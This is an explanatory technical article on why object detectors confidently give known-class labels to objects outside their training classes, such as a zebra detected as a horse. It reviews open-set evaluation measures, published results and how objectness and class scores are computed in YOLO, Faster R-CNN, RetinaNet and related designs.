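# Confident false detections: why object detectors label objects they were never trained on, and why objectness scores do not reject them

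## What does an object detector do with an object it was never trained on?

An object detector is a program, nowadays a neural network, that finds the objects in an image. For each object, it returns a rectangle around it (the bounding box), a class label such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance cameras rely on detectors. Unlike an image classifier, which gives the whole image a single label, a detector may return thirty boxes for one street scene, or none.

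A detector takes its labels from a fixed list of classes. Its builders choose the classes, collect images, and mark every object of those classes with a box and a name. Classes on the list are *known classes*. An object of any other class is an *unseen object*, and these are common because even a long list covers a tiny part of what a camera can capture. Ideally the detector would return nothing for an unseen object, but it often draws a box around it and attaches a known label, with a score as high as that of a correct detection.

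Open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed list of classes. They take a text prompt along with the image and search for whatever the prompt names. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent detector family that comes in fixed-list and open-vocabulary versions. The prompt still has to name the object, so this approach suits targets that the user knows in advance, as *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out. An object that nobody thought to name, such as the zebra, is mainly a problem for fixed-list detectors.

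### From image to list of boxes

What a detector can learn depends on what the annotators marked. Much of the research on unseen objects trains its detectors on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with twenty classes: person, six animals (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep), seven kinds of vehicle, and six indoor objects such as chairs and bottles. According to the *PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Complete Dataset* (2012), each training image comes with a file that gives a box and a label for each object of those classes. The file has no entry for anything else, so grass, sky, lamp posts and giraffes all count as *background*, and training lowers the class scores on background regions.

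A trained detector starts with far more boxes than it needs, usually around a thousand raw predictions per image according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025). Each prediction has scores for the known classes. Detectors compute these scores differently, and some multiply in an *objectness* score, which estimates whether the region contains any object of interest.

The detector then discards every box whose score falls below the *confidence threshold*. Montoya and colleagues describe the usual threshold as the value that gives the best accuracy on test images of the known classes. This choice doesn't take unseen objects into account.

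The next step is *non-maximum suppression* (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes. The detector usually produces several boxes for the same object, a few pixels apart. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others of the same class that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, needs NMS, as do most one-stage designs, which skip the proposals. Newer designs can do without it. DETR and its descendants, which use the transformer architecture, learn to output one box per object. YOLO26 by default returns at most 300 detections, each with four numbers for the box, one for the score and one for the class, but none to indicate that the object belongs to no known class.

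### A zebra and twenty labels

PASCAL VOC's twenty classes do not include zebra. When a detector trained on them processes a photograph of a zebra in grassland, several of its raw boxes still fit the animal well, because a zebra has a head, four legs and an outline much like a horse's. In an example with invented numbers, the best of these boxes scores 0.90 for "horse", 0.04 for "cow" and almost zero for the other eighteen classes. A threshold of 0.5 removes the boxes on grass and sky and leaves four "horse" boxes on the zebra, which NMS reduces to one. The final list contains only a horse at 0.90, and nothing in that entry distinguishes it from a detection of a real horse.

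The only other possible result is an empty list, which the detector returns only if all twenty class scores stay below the threshold on every box. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) write in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* that the network has to choose one of the known classes in such conditions. That is a little too strong, because a detector can always return nothing.

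Faster R-CNN and some other detectors have a separate output for background, but it is a weaker safeguard against false detections than it seems. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) note in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that these detectors read each class score on its own instead of picking the highest output overall, because background can outscore the correct class even on a known object. A "horse" score above the threshold therefore produces a box whatever the background score is.

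The zebra is a common example in this literature. Han, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, show Faster R-CNN, trained on VOC, labelling a zebra "horse" with high confidence. Sarkar (2024), in *Open Set Object Detection by Aligning Known Class Representations*, reports the same confusion even in detectors designed to flag unknown objects, and attributes it to the closeness of the two classes. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a giraffe labelled "horse" with confidence 0.96. Dhamija and colleagues ran VOC-trained detectors on pictures of elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches. Faster R-CNN returned a "cow" at 0.96 and a "horse" at 0.93, and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, returned a "cow" at 0.77. These individual pictures show that the error happens,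 but they can't be used to estimate how often.

Papers on the subject call objects of the known classes *in-distribution* (ID) and all others *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Montoya and colleagues further call an OOD object *near-OOD* if it resembles a known class and *far-OOD* if it doesn't. For the VOC classes, their near-OOD objects include the zebra, which resembles the horse; the bear and the fox, which resemble the dog; and the laptop, which resembles the television.

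### Which mistake is at issue

Detectors can also miss a real horse, or box it and label it "cow". Those mistakes involve a known class with examples in the training set, so more or better examples may help. Dhamija and colleagues argue that such mistakes point to a shortcoming in the training or the data, whereas a zebra labelled "horse" reflects a different problem, because no dataset can include samples of every class that a detector should reject. They call it "unrealistic" to expect rejection anyway. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the number of possible classes alone, since a detector might learn a general rule for rejection from limited examples. But their argument does explain why labelling unknown objects as known ones deserves separate treatment, and the rest of the discussion covers only that error.

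Detectors also make the related error of drawing boxes where there is no object. Dhamija and colleagues show ordinary scenery that a detector labelled "train" with a score of 0.86. Experiments rarely separate such boxes from boxes on unseen objects, because the usual OOD test images are supposed to contain no known object, so experimenters count every box on them as wrong, wherever it lies.

An empty list is the correct output for the zebra photograph when the detector's job is to find twenty classes, but it may not meet the user's needs. Montoya and colleagues count ignored unknown objects among the safety-critical failures, and a vehicle that receives no box for an animal on the road has no detection to brake for.

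### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

An "unseen" object may well have appeared in the training images without a label. Miller and colleagues distinguish *known unknowns*, which training presents as negative examples, from *unknown unknowns*, classes that never occur in training. In a detection dataset, the negative examples are whatever the annotators left without a box. Dhamija and colleagues give grass, trees and sky as typical cases, but some are whole objects. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found penguins and camels in images that a standard benchmark uses to represent the known classes.

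Dhamija and colleagues found that detectors still make false detections of unknown objects even though training teaches them to treat unlabelled objects as background. If a camel stands unlabelled in a training image, for example, the detector learns to treat that camel as background, which should make camels easier to reject. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) describe this training signal and cite the finding in *Towards Open World Object Detection*.

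In practice, the two kinds are hard to tell apart for any given class, because nobody records what the annotators left out. There is also no settled definition of an object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) gives the example of a car's tyres: if they count as objects, then every photograph of a car contains several unlabelled ones, and the border between "unseen object" and "background" depends on a convention.

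### What "hallucination" means for a detector

In language models, "hallucination" means fluent text with invented content. Research on vision-language models, which write text about images, uses the word in much the same way. In *HaloProbe* (2026), for instance, an object hallucination is a word in the generated text that names something absent from the picture, and the method checks for such words token by token.

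The term "hallucination" is newer and less settled for detectors. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021) applied it to detectors that reported missing parts where those parts would normally be, using the purpose-built DelftBikes dataset. Wu and colleagues use it more broadly, for confident predictions on OOD inputs. *Hallucination in LLMs*, a glossary entry from the detector company Ultralytics, reserves the term for generated content and counts a car labelled "truck" as a classification error. This has some merit because the zebra is in the picture and only its label is wrong. But "classification error" would also cover a horse labelled "cow", which is a different problem. A *hallucinated detection*, then, is a box on an unseen object, or on no object, that carries a known-class label and passes the confidence threshold.

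### The measures and the datasets

*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits an object. It is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area that they cover together. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted 20 pixels to the side of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33. Researchers commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5 to count a detection as a match.

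*Mean average precision* (mAP) is the standard measure of accuracy on the known classes. To compute it, an evaluator goes through each class's detections from most to least confident, tracking precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects those boxes have found. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 (the smallest) and 57.5 (the largest) on the MS-COCO dataset. But a high mAP is poor evidence about unseen objects. Dhamija and colleagues argue that the standard evaluations overestimate how a detector will do in the real world, because they group false boxes on unknown objects with false boxes on random texture and include too few tests of rejection.

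An *OOD filter* computes a second score for each finished box, based on how familiar its contents look, and rejects the boxes that score too low. *FPR95* is the share of OOD detections that the filter still accepts when its cut-off keeps 95% of the ID detections.

Suppose a detector returns 20 boxes on known objects and 10 on unseen ones. Keeping 95% of the known objects means keeping 19 of the 20. If the two lowest familiarity scores among them are 0.30 and 0.42, the cut-off is 0.42, which discards one correct detection. The boxes on unseen objects score 0.91, 0.80, 0.66, 0.55, 0.40, 0.38, 0.31, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08. Four of them reach the cut-off, so the FPR95 is 40%. A perfect filter would have an FPR95 of 0%, and random scores would give about 95%.

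*AUROC* needs no cut-off. The same boxes form 200 pairs of one known and one unseen object, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the known object has the higher familiarity score. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Montoya and colleagues stress that both measures cover only boxes that the detector returned, so they leave out a zebra without a box.

Four datasets supply nearly all the images in this research:

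- **PASCAL VOC** has the twenty everyday classes listed above.
- **BDD100K** consists of driving scenes, with classes such as car and pedestrian.
- **MS-COCO** has 80 classes in 12 broader categories; 20 of them are the VOC classes, and the other 60 include the zebra and the giraffe.
- **OpenImages** is a large general collection with some very fine labels, down to "hedgehog" and "human nose".

Du and colleagues established the usual experimental setup in 2022, when they introduced a retraining method called VOS. Experimenters train the detector on PASCAL VOC or BDD100K, whose classes become the known ones, and take the unseen objects from selected MS-COCO and OpenImages pictures that are supposed to contain none of those classes.

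## How often do detectors label unseen objects, and how confident are they?

In 2020, Dhamija and colleagues carried out the first *open-set* evaluation of object detectors, in which the test images contained objects from classes the detectors were not trained on. They took detectors trained only on the twenty VOC classes and measured how far precision fell when the test images also included other objects.

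The three detectors in the comparison reject regions in different ways. Faster R-CNN gives each region 21 probabilities that sum to one, twenty for the classes and one for background. RetinaNet scores each class independently and has no background output, so an unseen object should get twenty low scores. A region that shows a cat on someone's lap can score high for both "cat" and "person". YOLOv2, another one-stage detector, first estimates whether the region contains a known object and then scores the classes. Some older detectors, such as OverFeat, had class probabilities that summed to one with no background option, so they had to assign every region to one of the known classes. Researchers abandoned that design because it made so many false detections.

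None of the three newer designs solved the problem. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet labelled unseen objects "cow" with high confidence, and YOLOv2's first estimate was also high for many unseen objects. Dhamija and colleagues trace the errors partly to what they call open-space risk. A classifier learns to separate horses from the other things in its training images, but training sets no outer limit on what counts as a horse, so an object unlike any horse in the training set can still get a high "horse" score. The researchers add that a background class helps to reject some unknown objects but leaves this risk unbounded.

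### Two ways to count the errors

Dhamija and colleagues introduced a measure called *Wilderness Impact* (WI). It compares a detector's precision on images of known objects (closed-set) with its precision once unseen objects are in the test as well (open-set):

WI = (closed-set precision ÷ open-set precision) − 1

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes on the known objects and 80 are correct, so its precision is 0.80. Images with unseen objects then add 25 false boxes, which lowers precision to 80/125, or 0.64, and gives a WI of 0.80/0.64 − 1 = 0.25. This equals the 25 extra false boxes divided by the original 100, so WI has two weaknesses. It roughly doubles if the experimenter adds twice as many images of unseen objects, even though the detector is the same. And a detector that returns 200 boxes on the known objects, still with only 80 correct, gets a WI of 0.125 for the same 25 errors, which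 looks like an improvement.

A simpler measure, *Absolute Open-Set Error* (A-OSE), is the number of unseen objects that the detector labels as a known class. Miller and colleagues proposed it in their study of dropout sampling, a way to estimate how uncertain a detector is. Dropout switches off a random part of the network, and engineers normally use it only in training. Miller and colleagues left it on at test time, ran each image through the network repeatedly and grouped the boxes that overlapped. If a zebra is labelled "horse" in some runs and "cow" in others, the averaged scores spread over several classes and the detection counts as uncertain. This method reveals only some of the errors, because the detector may label a zebra "horse" in every run.

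Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues argue in *Open-set object detection* (2024) that WI and A-OSE each measure only one type of error. A detector that returned no boxes would have an A-OSE of zero. WI is also meaningless on images that contain only unseen objects, because there is no closed-set precision to compare with.

### Why raw counts are not comparable between detectors

A-OSE depends on the confidence threshold, and the same threshold can be stricter in one detector than in another. For example, a threshold of 0.5 isn't equally strict for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, because Faster R-CNN's 21 scores for each box must add up to 1, while RetinaNet scores each class independently.

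Even for a single detector, the number of unseen objects given a known label (A-OSE) varies considerably with the threshold. Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inherent Robustness of One-Stage Object Detection against Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained the one-stage detector YOLOv8 on VOC and tested it on 897 COCO images with 2,658 annotated unseen objects. With one of their OOD filters in place, A-OSE rose from 368 at a threshold of 0.05 to 483 at 0.01 and 536 at 0.005, a 46% increase overall with no change to the network.

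Comparisons between methods are even less reliable. Ammar and colleagues tested several detectors modified to report unknown objects, all trained on VOC, on the combined VOC and COCO test images. The A-OSE was 3,712 for OpenDet (Han and colleagues), 8,279 for ORE (Joseph and colleagues), 41,643 for OW-DETR, a transformer detector, and 44,224 for RandBox, which replaces the usual region proposals with random boxes. OW-DETR made about five times as many errors as ORE in this test, but only 17% more on the 897 images used by Martinez-Seras and colleagues (569 versus 485).

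The two studies used different test images and possibly different thresholds, so we can't tell which ratio is closer to the truth. Ammar and colleagues conclude from their results that measures taken at fixed thresholds cannot properly assess how detectors handle unknown objects. A better comparison would set each detector's threshold so that they all find the same share of known objects, then report the share of unseen objects each one labels.

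### The share of unseen objects that get a known label

Montoya and colleagues came closer to this in 2025. They divide A-OSE by the number of labelled unseen objects, which makes results from different image sets comparable. They ran three types of detector on the same images: Faster R-CNN, the smallest version of YOLOv8, and RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector. They manually removed test images that contained known objects.

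Their published figures describe detectors with an OOD filter attached, but we can use them to estimate the share of unseen objects labelled without one. An unfiltered detector gives every box a known label, and the filter either keeps that label or changes it to "unknown". Adding the shares of unseen objects in these two groups, counting only objects with a well-fitting box (an IoU of at least 0.5), gives approximately the proportion that the detector originally labelled. For Faster R-CNN on the near-OOD images from COCO, for example, one filter left 44.6% of the objects with a known label and marked 0.2% as unknown, so the detector must have labelled about 45%. The sum varies by up to about six percentage points between filters. The table uses the filter that marks the fewest unseen objects as unknown, since it changes the detector's output least.

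| Known classes and test images | Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | YOLOv8 (one-stage) | RT-DETR (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, near-OOD, COCO | 45% | 47% | 24% |
| VOC, near-OOD, OpenImages | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| VOC, far-OOD, COCO | 21% | 26% | 8% |
| VOC, far-OOD, OpenImages | 13% | 18% | 16% |
| BDD100K, COCO | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | 4% | 5% | 21% |

Detectors label unseen objects far more often when the objects resemble a known class. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 label more than a third of near-OOD objects, between an eighth and a quarter of far-OOD objects, and about one in twenty in the group Montoya and colleagues call "farther", where the detector knows only the classes of driving scenes and the pictures show everyday objects. However, their near-OOD group includes not only zebras and foxes but also spoons, carrots and apples, which they pair with the VOC class "dining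 table", so some of the nearness may come from an object's usual surroundings rather than its appearance.

When a detector does not give an unseen object a known label, it has usually drawn no box around the object. The low rates for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 in the bottom rows come from missing nearly everything, not from recognising objects as unfamiliar.

RT-DETR does not follow this pattern. On COCO images it labels far fewer unseen objects than the other two when trained on the VOC classes, and about five times as many when trained on the driving classes. Montoya and colleagues started from a version of RT-DETR already trained on COCO, where zebra and bear are labelled classes. The network had therefore learned to tell a zebra from a horse before its class list was reduced to twenty. That would explain why its advantage nearly disappears on OpenImages, which has many animals that COCO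 lacks. The earlier training might also explain the high rates in the bottom rows, if the network could still find everyday objects but had only driving labels to give them. This is a guess, but even if it is wrong, the RT-DETR column is weak evidence about transformers in general.

The driving detectors also show that mAP is a poor guide to this error. All three have almost the same mAP on the BDD100K classes, between 31.2 and 33.3, but on COCO images one labels 29% of the unseen objects and the others label 5% or 6%.

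### False boxes per image

The shares in the table leave out boxes that match no labelled object, but other figures from Montoya and colleagues give an idea of how many there are. One filter rejected nearly all of the driving RT-DETR's boxes, 95% on COCO images and 99% on OpenImages images. Only 33% of the rejected boxes matched a labelled unseen object on COCO, and 12% on OpenImages. For every false label on an annotated object, the detector therefore produced about three boxes in total on COCO and eight on OpenImages. The extra boxes may lie on objects that nobody annotated, on parts of objects or on plain background, or they may fit an object too loosely to count as a match.

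The share of images with at least one detection is closer to what a user would notice. On an earlier version of the test images, Faster R-CNN trained on VOC returned at least one box in 64% of the COCO pictures and 73% of the OpenImages pictures. Trained on BDD100K, it did so in 55% and 41%. Some of those boxes were correct, because about 250 of the pictures contained known objects, such as people and dining tables, that should not have been there. The error is still common, since almost none of the pictures should have had a box.

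### Are one-stage detectors inherently more robust?

Martinez-Seras and colleagues argue that they are (final version in *Neural Networks*, 2026). Their main evidence is A-OSE on the 897 COCO images described above. With the same filter, which rejects a box when its highest class probability is low, Faster R-CNN mislabelled 588 of the 2,658 unseen objects (22%) and YOLOv8 mislabelled 123 (5%). The best combination of filters reduced YOLOv8's count to 79.

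These counts describe a detector and a filter together. The article gives no count for YOLOv8 alone, but the sum used for the table above gives a rough one. With the simple filter and a threshold of 0.05, YOLOv8 mislabelled 5% of the unseen objects and correctly marked 15% as unknown, so it had put boxes on about 20%. Faster R-CNN had put boxes on about 37%. At a threshold of 0.005, YOLOv8 put boxes on about 35%, so much of the difference between the two detectors comes from the threshold that the experimenters chose.

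The rest of the gap comes from the filter, which removed about three quarters of YOLOv8's false labels and about two fifths of Faster R-CNN's. In Montoya and colleagues' tests, the same kind of filter also worked better on YOLOv8 than on Faster R-CNN when the detectors were trained on the VOC classes, but worse when they were trained on the driving classes. Before filtering, their YOLOv8 labelled slightly more unseen objects than Faster R-CNN in all six comparisons.

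Martinez-Seras and colleagues attribute the robustness to leaving the detector unchanged, whereas rival methods retrain it to recognise unknown objects. Their own results count against this explanation. Faster R-CNN with three filters that need no retraining has an A-OSE between 470 and 604, and two of the retrained detectors do better, UnSniffer at 398 and one configuration of VOS at 409.

The evidence that one-stage detectors have an inherent advantage is weak. It comes from a single detector family, and RetinaNet, also a one-stage detector, produced one of the false cows in 2020. The safer conclusion is that YOLOv8's class scores sometimes separate known from unseen objects better than Faster R-CNN's do.

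### How confident are the false detections?

Individual scores such as 0.96 show that a false detection can be as confident as a correct one, but finding out how typical they are requires comparing whole sets of scores. Montoya and colleagues ranked the boxes that had passed the confidence threshold by their highest class probability, which in Faster R-CNN is essentially the confidence score.

For Faster R-CNN trained on VOC, the AUROC was between 70% and 77% on the four sets of unseen objects. False detections were less confident on average than detections on known-class images, but the two groups' confidence scores overlapped heavily. A cut-off that kept 95% of the boxes on the known-class images also kept 88% to 90% of the false detections.

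YOLOv8 did somewhat better on the same sets. Its AUROC was between 81% and 85%, and a 95% cut-off accepted 64% to 74% of its false boxes. RT-DETR's results varied most. On near-OOD objects from COCO, which were probably in its earlier training data, its AUROC was 94% and the cut-off accepted only 22% of the false boxes. On near-OOD objects from OpenImages, its AUROC fell to 63% and the share accepted rose to 79%.

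These figures may slightly overstate the overlap. Montoya and colleagues follow the usual practice of counting every box on the known-class images as correct, even the wrong ones. If the wrong boxes tend to have low scores, they lower the scores of the group counted as correct.

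## What is an objectness score, and how is it computed?

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) defines objectness as a measure of membership in a set of object classes, as opposed to background. For a detector trained on VOC, that set is the twenty VOC classes. A zebra is not among them, so it should get a low score by this definition, but training often leaves it with a high one. Only some detectors multiply the objectness score into the confidence score. Others compute one but leave it out of the final result, and most recent designs have none.

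| Design | Separate objectness score? | Output for background? | Confidence score for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early YOLO | Yes | No | Objectness × class score |
| Faster R-CNN | In the first stage | In the second stage | Second-stage class score |
| RetinaNet | No | No | Class score |
| YOLOX | Yes | No | Objectness × class score |
| YOLOv8, YOLOv10, YOLO26 | No | No | Class score |
| DETR | No | Yes ("no object") | Class score |
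| RT-DETR | No | No | Class score |

In most of these designs, the last layer of the network produces raw numbers called *logits*, which can be positive or negative. One of two functions then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1. The *sigmoid* treats each logit on its own:

sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The sigmoid converts a logit of 0 to 0.5, a logit of 3 to 0.95 and a logit of −2 to 0.12. The *softmax* converts a group of logits together. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the scores add up to 1.

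A *loss* function measures how far each score is from its target, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The most common loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no output with score p, the loss is −log p if the answer is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no.

### Early YOLO: objectness times class score

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO detector, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, which makes 98 boxes per image. Each box has its own objectness score, but the two boxes in a cell share one set of twenty class scores.

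If the centre of a labelled object falls in a cell, that cell is responsible for detecting it, and training assigns the object to whichever of the cell's two boxes fits it better. The target for a box's objectness score is:

objectness target = Pr(object) × IoU

For the box assigned to an object, Pr(object) is 1, so the target is the IoU between the predicted box and the labelled one. A box that is 20 pixels off, as in the earlier IoU example, has a target of 0.67. All other boxes have a target of zero. The score therefore combines estimates of whether a labelled object is there and how well the box fits it.

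The loss is the squared difference between score and target, but Redmon and colleagues give it only half weight for boxes without an object. Most cells in an image are empty, and at full weight they often dominated the loss over the few cells that contained an object. The half weight also raises the scores of ambiguous regions. Suppose the network cannot tell a set of regions apart. Half of them contain a labelled object and have a target of 0.8, the IoU, while the rest contain none and have a target of 0. With equal weights, the loss would be lowest at a score of 0.40, the average of the targets, but the half weight raises that score to 0.53.

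The class scores also have a squared-error loss, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nineteen, but it applies only in cells that hold a labelled object. In a cell full of grass, training lowers only the objectness score and does not adjust the class scores. The class scores are therefore *conditional*, meaning that they estimate which known class an object belongs to, assuming the cell holds an object.

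At test time the detector multiplies the two parts:

confidence score = Pr(class | object) × objectness

### The zebra's score

Suppose a detector of this kind gives a box around a zebra an objectness score of 0.90 and a conditional "horse" score of 0.80 (both numbers are invented). The confidence score for "horse" is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. If the confidence threshold is 0.25, the detector reports a horse because 0.72 is above the threshold.

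The box would be rejected only if the "horse" score and every other class score were below 0.25 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.28. If the twenty class scores add up to 1, this can happen only when at least four classes share the total. A zebra that looked about equally like a horse, a cow, a sheep and a dog could be rejected in this way. But a zebra that looks somewhat like a horse and much less like anything else on the list will get a high "horse" score, however weak the resemblance is. The conditional scores can reflect uncertainty about *which* known class is right, but not the possibility that none of them is, so they can't be used to reject a box because its contents are unfamiliar.

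The first YOLO's class scores tend to add up to nearly 1 because their training targets always add up to 1, although the network has no constraint that guarantees it. YOLOv2 uses a softmax, which makes the scores add up to exactly 1. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so strong and weak evidence can give the same result. In the next table, the "horse" logit is 4.33 higher than each of the other nineteen for both the horse and the zebra, but all the zebra's logits are five lower than the horse's.

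| | "Horse" logit | Each other logit | Softmax score for "horse" | Confidence with softmax | Sigmoid score for "horse" | Confidence with sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real horse | 3.00 | −1.33 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Zebra | −2.00 | −6.33 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Objectness is 0.90 in every case. The softmax gives the two animals identical confidence scores. An independent sigmoid for each class allows all twenty class scores to be low at once, so the zebra's confidence score falls to 0.11 and the threshold removes the box.

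Independent sigmoids make rejection possible but do not guarantee it. If the zebra's "horse" logit were 1.39 instead of −2, the sigmoid score would be 0.80 and the confidence score would be 0.72 again. Independent sigmoids help when unseen objects produce low logits, which depends on training.

### Faster R-CNN: objectness as a ranking

Faster R-CNN computes objectness in its first stage, a small network called the *region proposal network*. This network slides across a grid of image features and, at each position, uses nine reference boxes, or *anchors*, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, the network predicts an objectness score and a correction that moves the anchor to fit a nearby object.

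The training target depends on how well the anchor overlaps the labelled objects:

- An anchor with an IoU above 0.7 with any labelled object is positive. So is the best-fitting anchor for each object, which guarantees that every object has at least one.
- An anchor that isn't positive and has an IoU below 0.3 with every labelled object is negative.
- Training ignores all other anchors.

This target is either yes or no, unlike YOLO's, and does not distinguish among the twenty classes. The loss is two-class cross-entropy. Because negative anchors far outnumber positive ones, each training step uses a random sample of 256 anchors from one image, at most half of them positive.

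At test time, the network first applies NMS to the proposals, with an IoU threshold of 0.7. It then ranks the remaining proposals by objectness and passes the top ones, typically 300, to the second stage. Because there is no minimum score, even a photograph of an empty meadow yields proposals. A low objectness score therefore keeps a zebra out of the second stage only if enough other regions in the same picture score higher.

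To test how much this ranking contributes, Ren and colleagues kept a trained second stage fixed and changed only the proposals it received on VOC images. mAP was 55.1% with the 100 highest-ranked proposals and 44.6% with 100 random ones. With 1,000 proposals, the ranking made little difference (56.3% with it and 55.8% without). The experiment covers only known classes, but it indicates that objectness in this design serves to save computation by putting promising regions first, while the second stage does nearly all the rejecting.

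The second stage classifies each proposal. *UADet* (Cheng, Liu and Han, 2024) expresses this stage's scores for the known classes and background as a softmax. The stage is trained with cross-entropy loss, and a proposal's target is the class of a labelled object if it overlaps that object with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5, and background otherwise. The final confidence score is the class score from this stage and does not include the first-stage objectness. If the zebra's proposal had an objectness of 0.90, that would only have helped it into the top 300 proposals.

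The background output lets the softmax assign probability to "none of these classes", which YOLO's conditional scores cannot do. With the zebra's logits from the table and a background logit of 0, the "horse" score is 0.12 and background gets most of the rest. This prevents a confident "horse" label only if the background logit is high enough. If it were −4, the "horse" score would be 0.72, even though the "horse" logit is just as low.

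### RetinaNet: one independent score per class

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, which scores about 100,000 anchors per image directly. It gives each anchor an independent sigmoid score for each known class.

An anchor whose IoU with a labelled horse is at least 0.5 has a target of 1 for "horse" and 0 for the other classes. An anchor whose IoU with every labelled object is below 0.4 counts as background, and its target is 0 for all twenty classes. Training ignores the anchors in between. Every class output is thus trained to be 0 on background, whereas in the first YOLO the class scores received no training on background.

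The difficulty is that nearly all of the 100,000 anchors are background, and most of them are easy. Each contributes only a small loss, but together they outweigh the rare anchors on objects. Two-stage detectors largely avoid this problem, since the first stage discards most of the background and training then samples what is left, often with three background regions for each object. Lin and colleagues keep all the anchors and change the loss instead. Their *focal loss* is:

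focal loss = −α × (1 − p)² × log p

Here p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer, and α is 0.25 when the correct answer is yes and 0.75 when it is no. The factor (1 − p)² shrinks the loss when p is close to 1.

Background anchors should have a "horse" score of 0. If one scores 0.1 and another scores 0.9, ordinary cross-entropy penalises the second about 22 times as much as the first, while the focal loss penalises it about 1,770 times as much. Training with the focal loss therefore concentrates on background regions that score high for some known class. Those regions all come from the training images, so the loss can only correct errors on things that appear in them.

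Lin and colleagues also set the network's starting values so that every class score begins low, near 0.01. Training then has to raise the scores on objects of the known classes. Without this step, their first attempt to train with ordinary cross-entropy failed.

At test time, RetinaNet discards scores below 0.05, keeps at most the 1,000 highest-scoring predictions from each feature level, and applies NMS. The 0.05 limit is much lower than the threshold a user would normally set. The zebra with a "horse" logit of −2 has a confidence score of 0.12, so it would pass the 0.05 limit but fail a threshold of 0.25. With a logit of 1.39, its score would be 0.80 and it would pass both. In the earlier example, multiplying by an objectness of 0.90 reduced a score of 0.80 to 0.72, but RetinaNet has no second factor, so the score stays at 0.80.

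### YOLOX and the YOLO versions without objectness

The YOLO family kept a separate objectness score for several years. *YOLOX* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) splits the detection layers into two branches, one for the class scores and one for the box, and adds an objectness output to the box branch. It trains both the class scores and objectness with a binary cross-entropy loss, the yes-or-no form described above.

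YOLOX chooses its positive examples with a procedure called SimOTA. For each labelled object, SimOTA adds the classification loss and a weighted box loss for each prediction near the object's centre. The predictions with the lowest totals become positives, and their number varies from object to object. All other predictions become negatives, without the ignored middle range of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. A prediction that fits a horse reasonably well can therefore have an objectness target of zero if other predictions fit the horse better. YOLOX's objectness score reflects whether an object is present and, partly, whether the location is the best place from which to predict it.

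At test time, YOLOX multiplies objectness by the class score, as the first YOLO did. But YOLOX computes each class score with an independent sigmoid, so the calculation in the right-hand columns of the zebra table applies. The confidence score can fall below the threshold because the objectness score is low or because the scores for all the known classes are low.

Later YOLO versions dropped the separate objectness score. Ultralytics documents the raw output of YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26 as 8,400 candidate boxes for a 640-pixel image, each with four numbers for its position and size and one score for each class. With the 80 COCO classes, that makes 84 numbers per box, and a separate objectness score would add an 85th.

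The detection layer in Ultralytics' published code has no separate objectness output. Its only scores are class scores, which it computes by applying a sigmoid to each class logit. Training applies a binary cross-entropy loss to each class score. At a location matched to a labelled horse, the target for "horse" rises with the fit of the predicted box. At locations not matched to any labelled object, all the targets are zero. The class scores are therefore trained to reflect both whether an object is present and how well the box fits it, as the first YOLO's objectness score was.

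YOLOv10, which introduced a training scheme that makes NMS unnecessary, also outputs class scores but no objectness score. The same is true of YOLO26, the newest released family; Jocher and colleagues list its successor, YOLO27, as an unreleased preview. For filtering these models' detections, the nearest substitute for objectness is the highest class score, which is already the confidence score.

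YOLO26 can run with or without NMS, and the version without it uses the class scores twice. It first selects the 300 locations with the highest top class scores. It then pairs each of these locations with every class and keeps the 300 pairs with the highest scores. By default, a location can have more than one label, so a box on a zebra could appear in the output twice, for example as "horse" at 0.60 and as "cow" at 0.45. The detector treats these as separate detections, and both pass a threshold of 0.25, though a user might read the pair as a sign of doubt.

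A detector without an objectness score is not necessarily worse at rejecting unseen objects. In the first YOLO, only the objectness score was trained on background regions. In YOLOv8 and its successors, every class score is, so the "horse" score is trained to stay low on grass, fences and anything else the annotators left unlabelled. However, these detectors no longer multiply the class score by an objectness score, so a "horse" score of 0.80 on a zebra gives a confidence score of 0.80.

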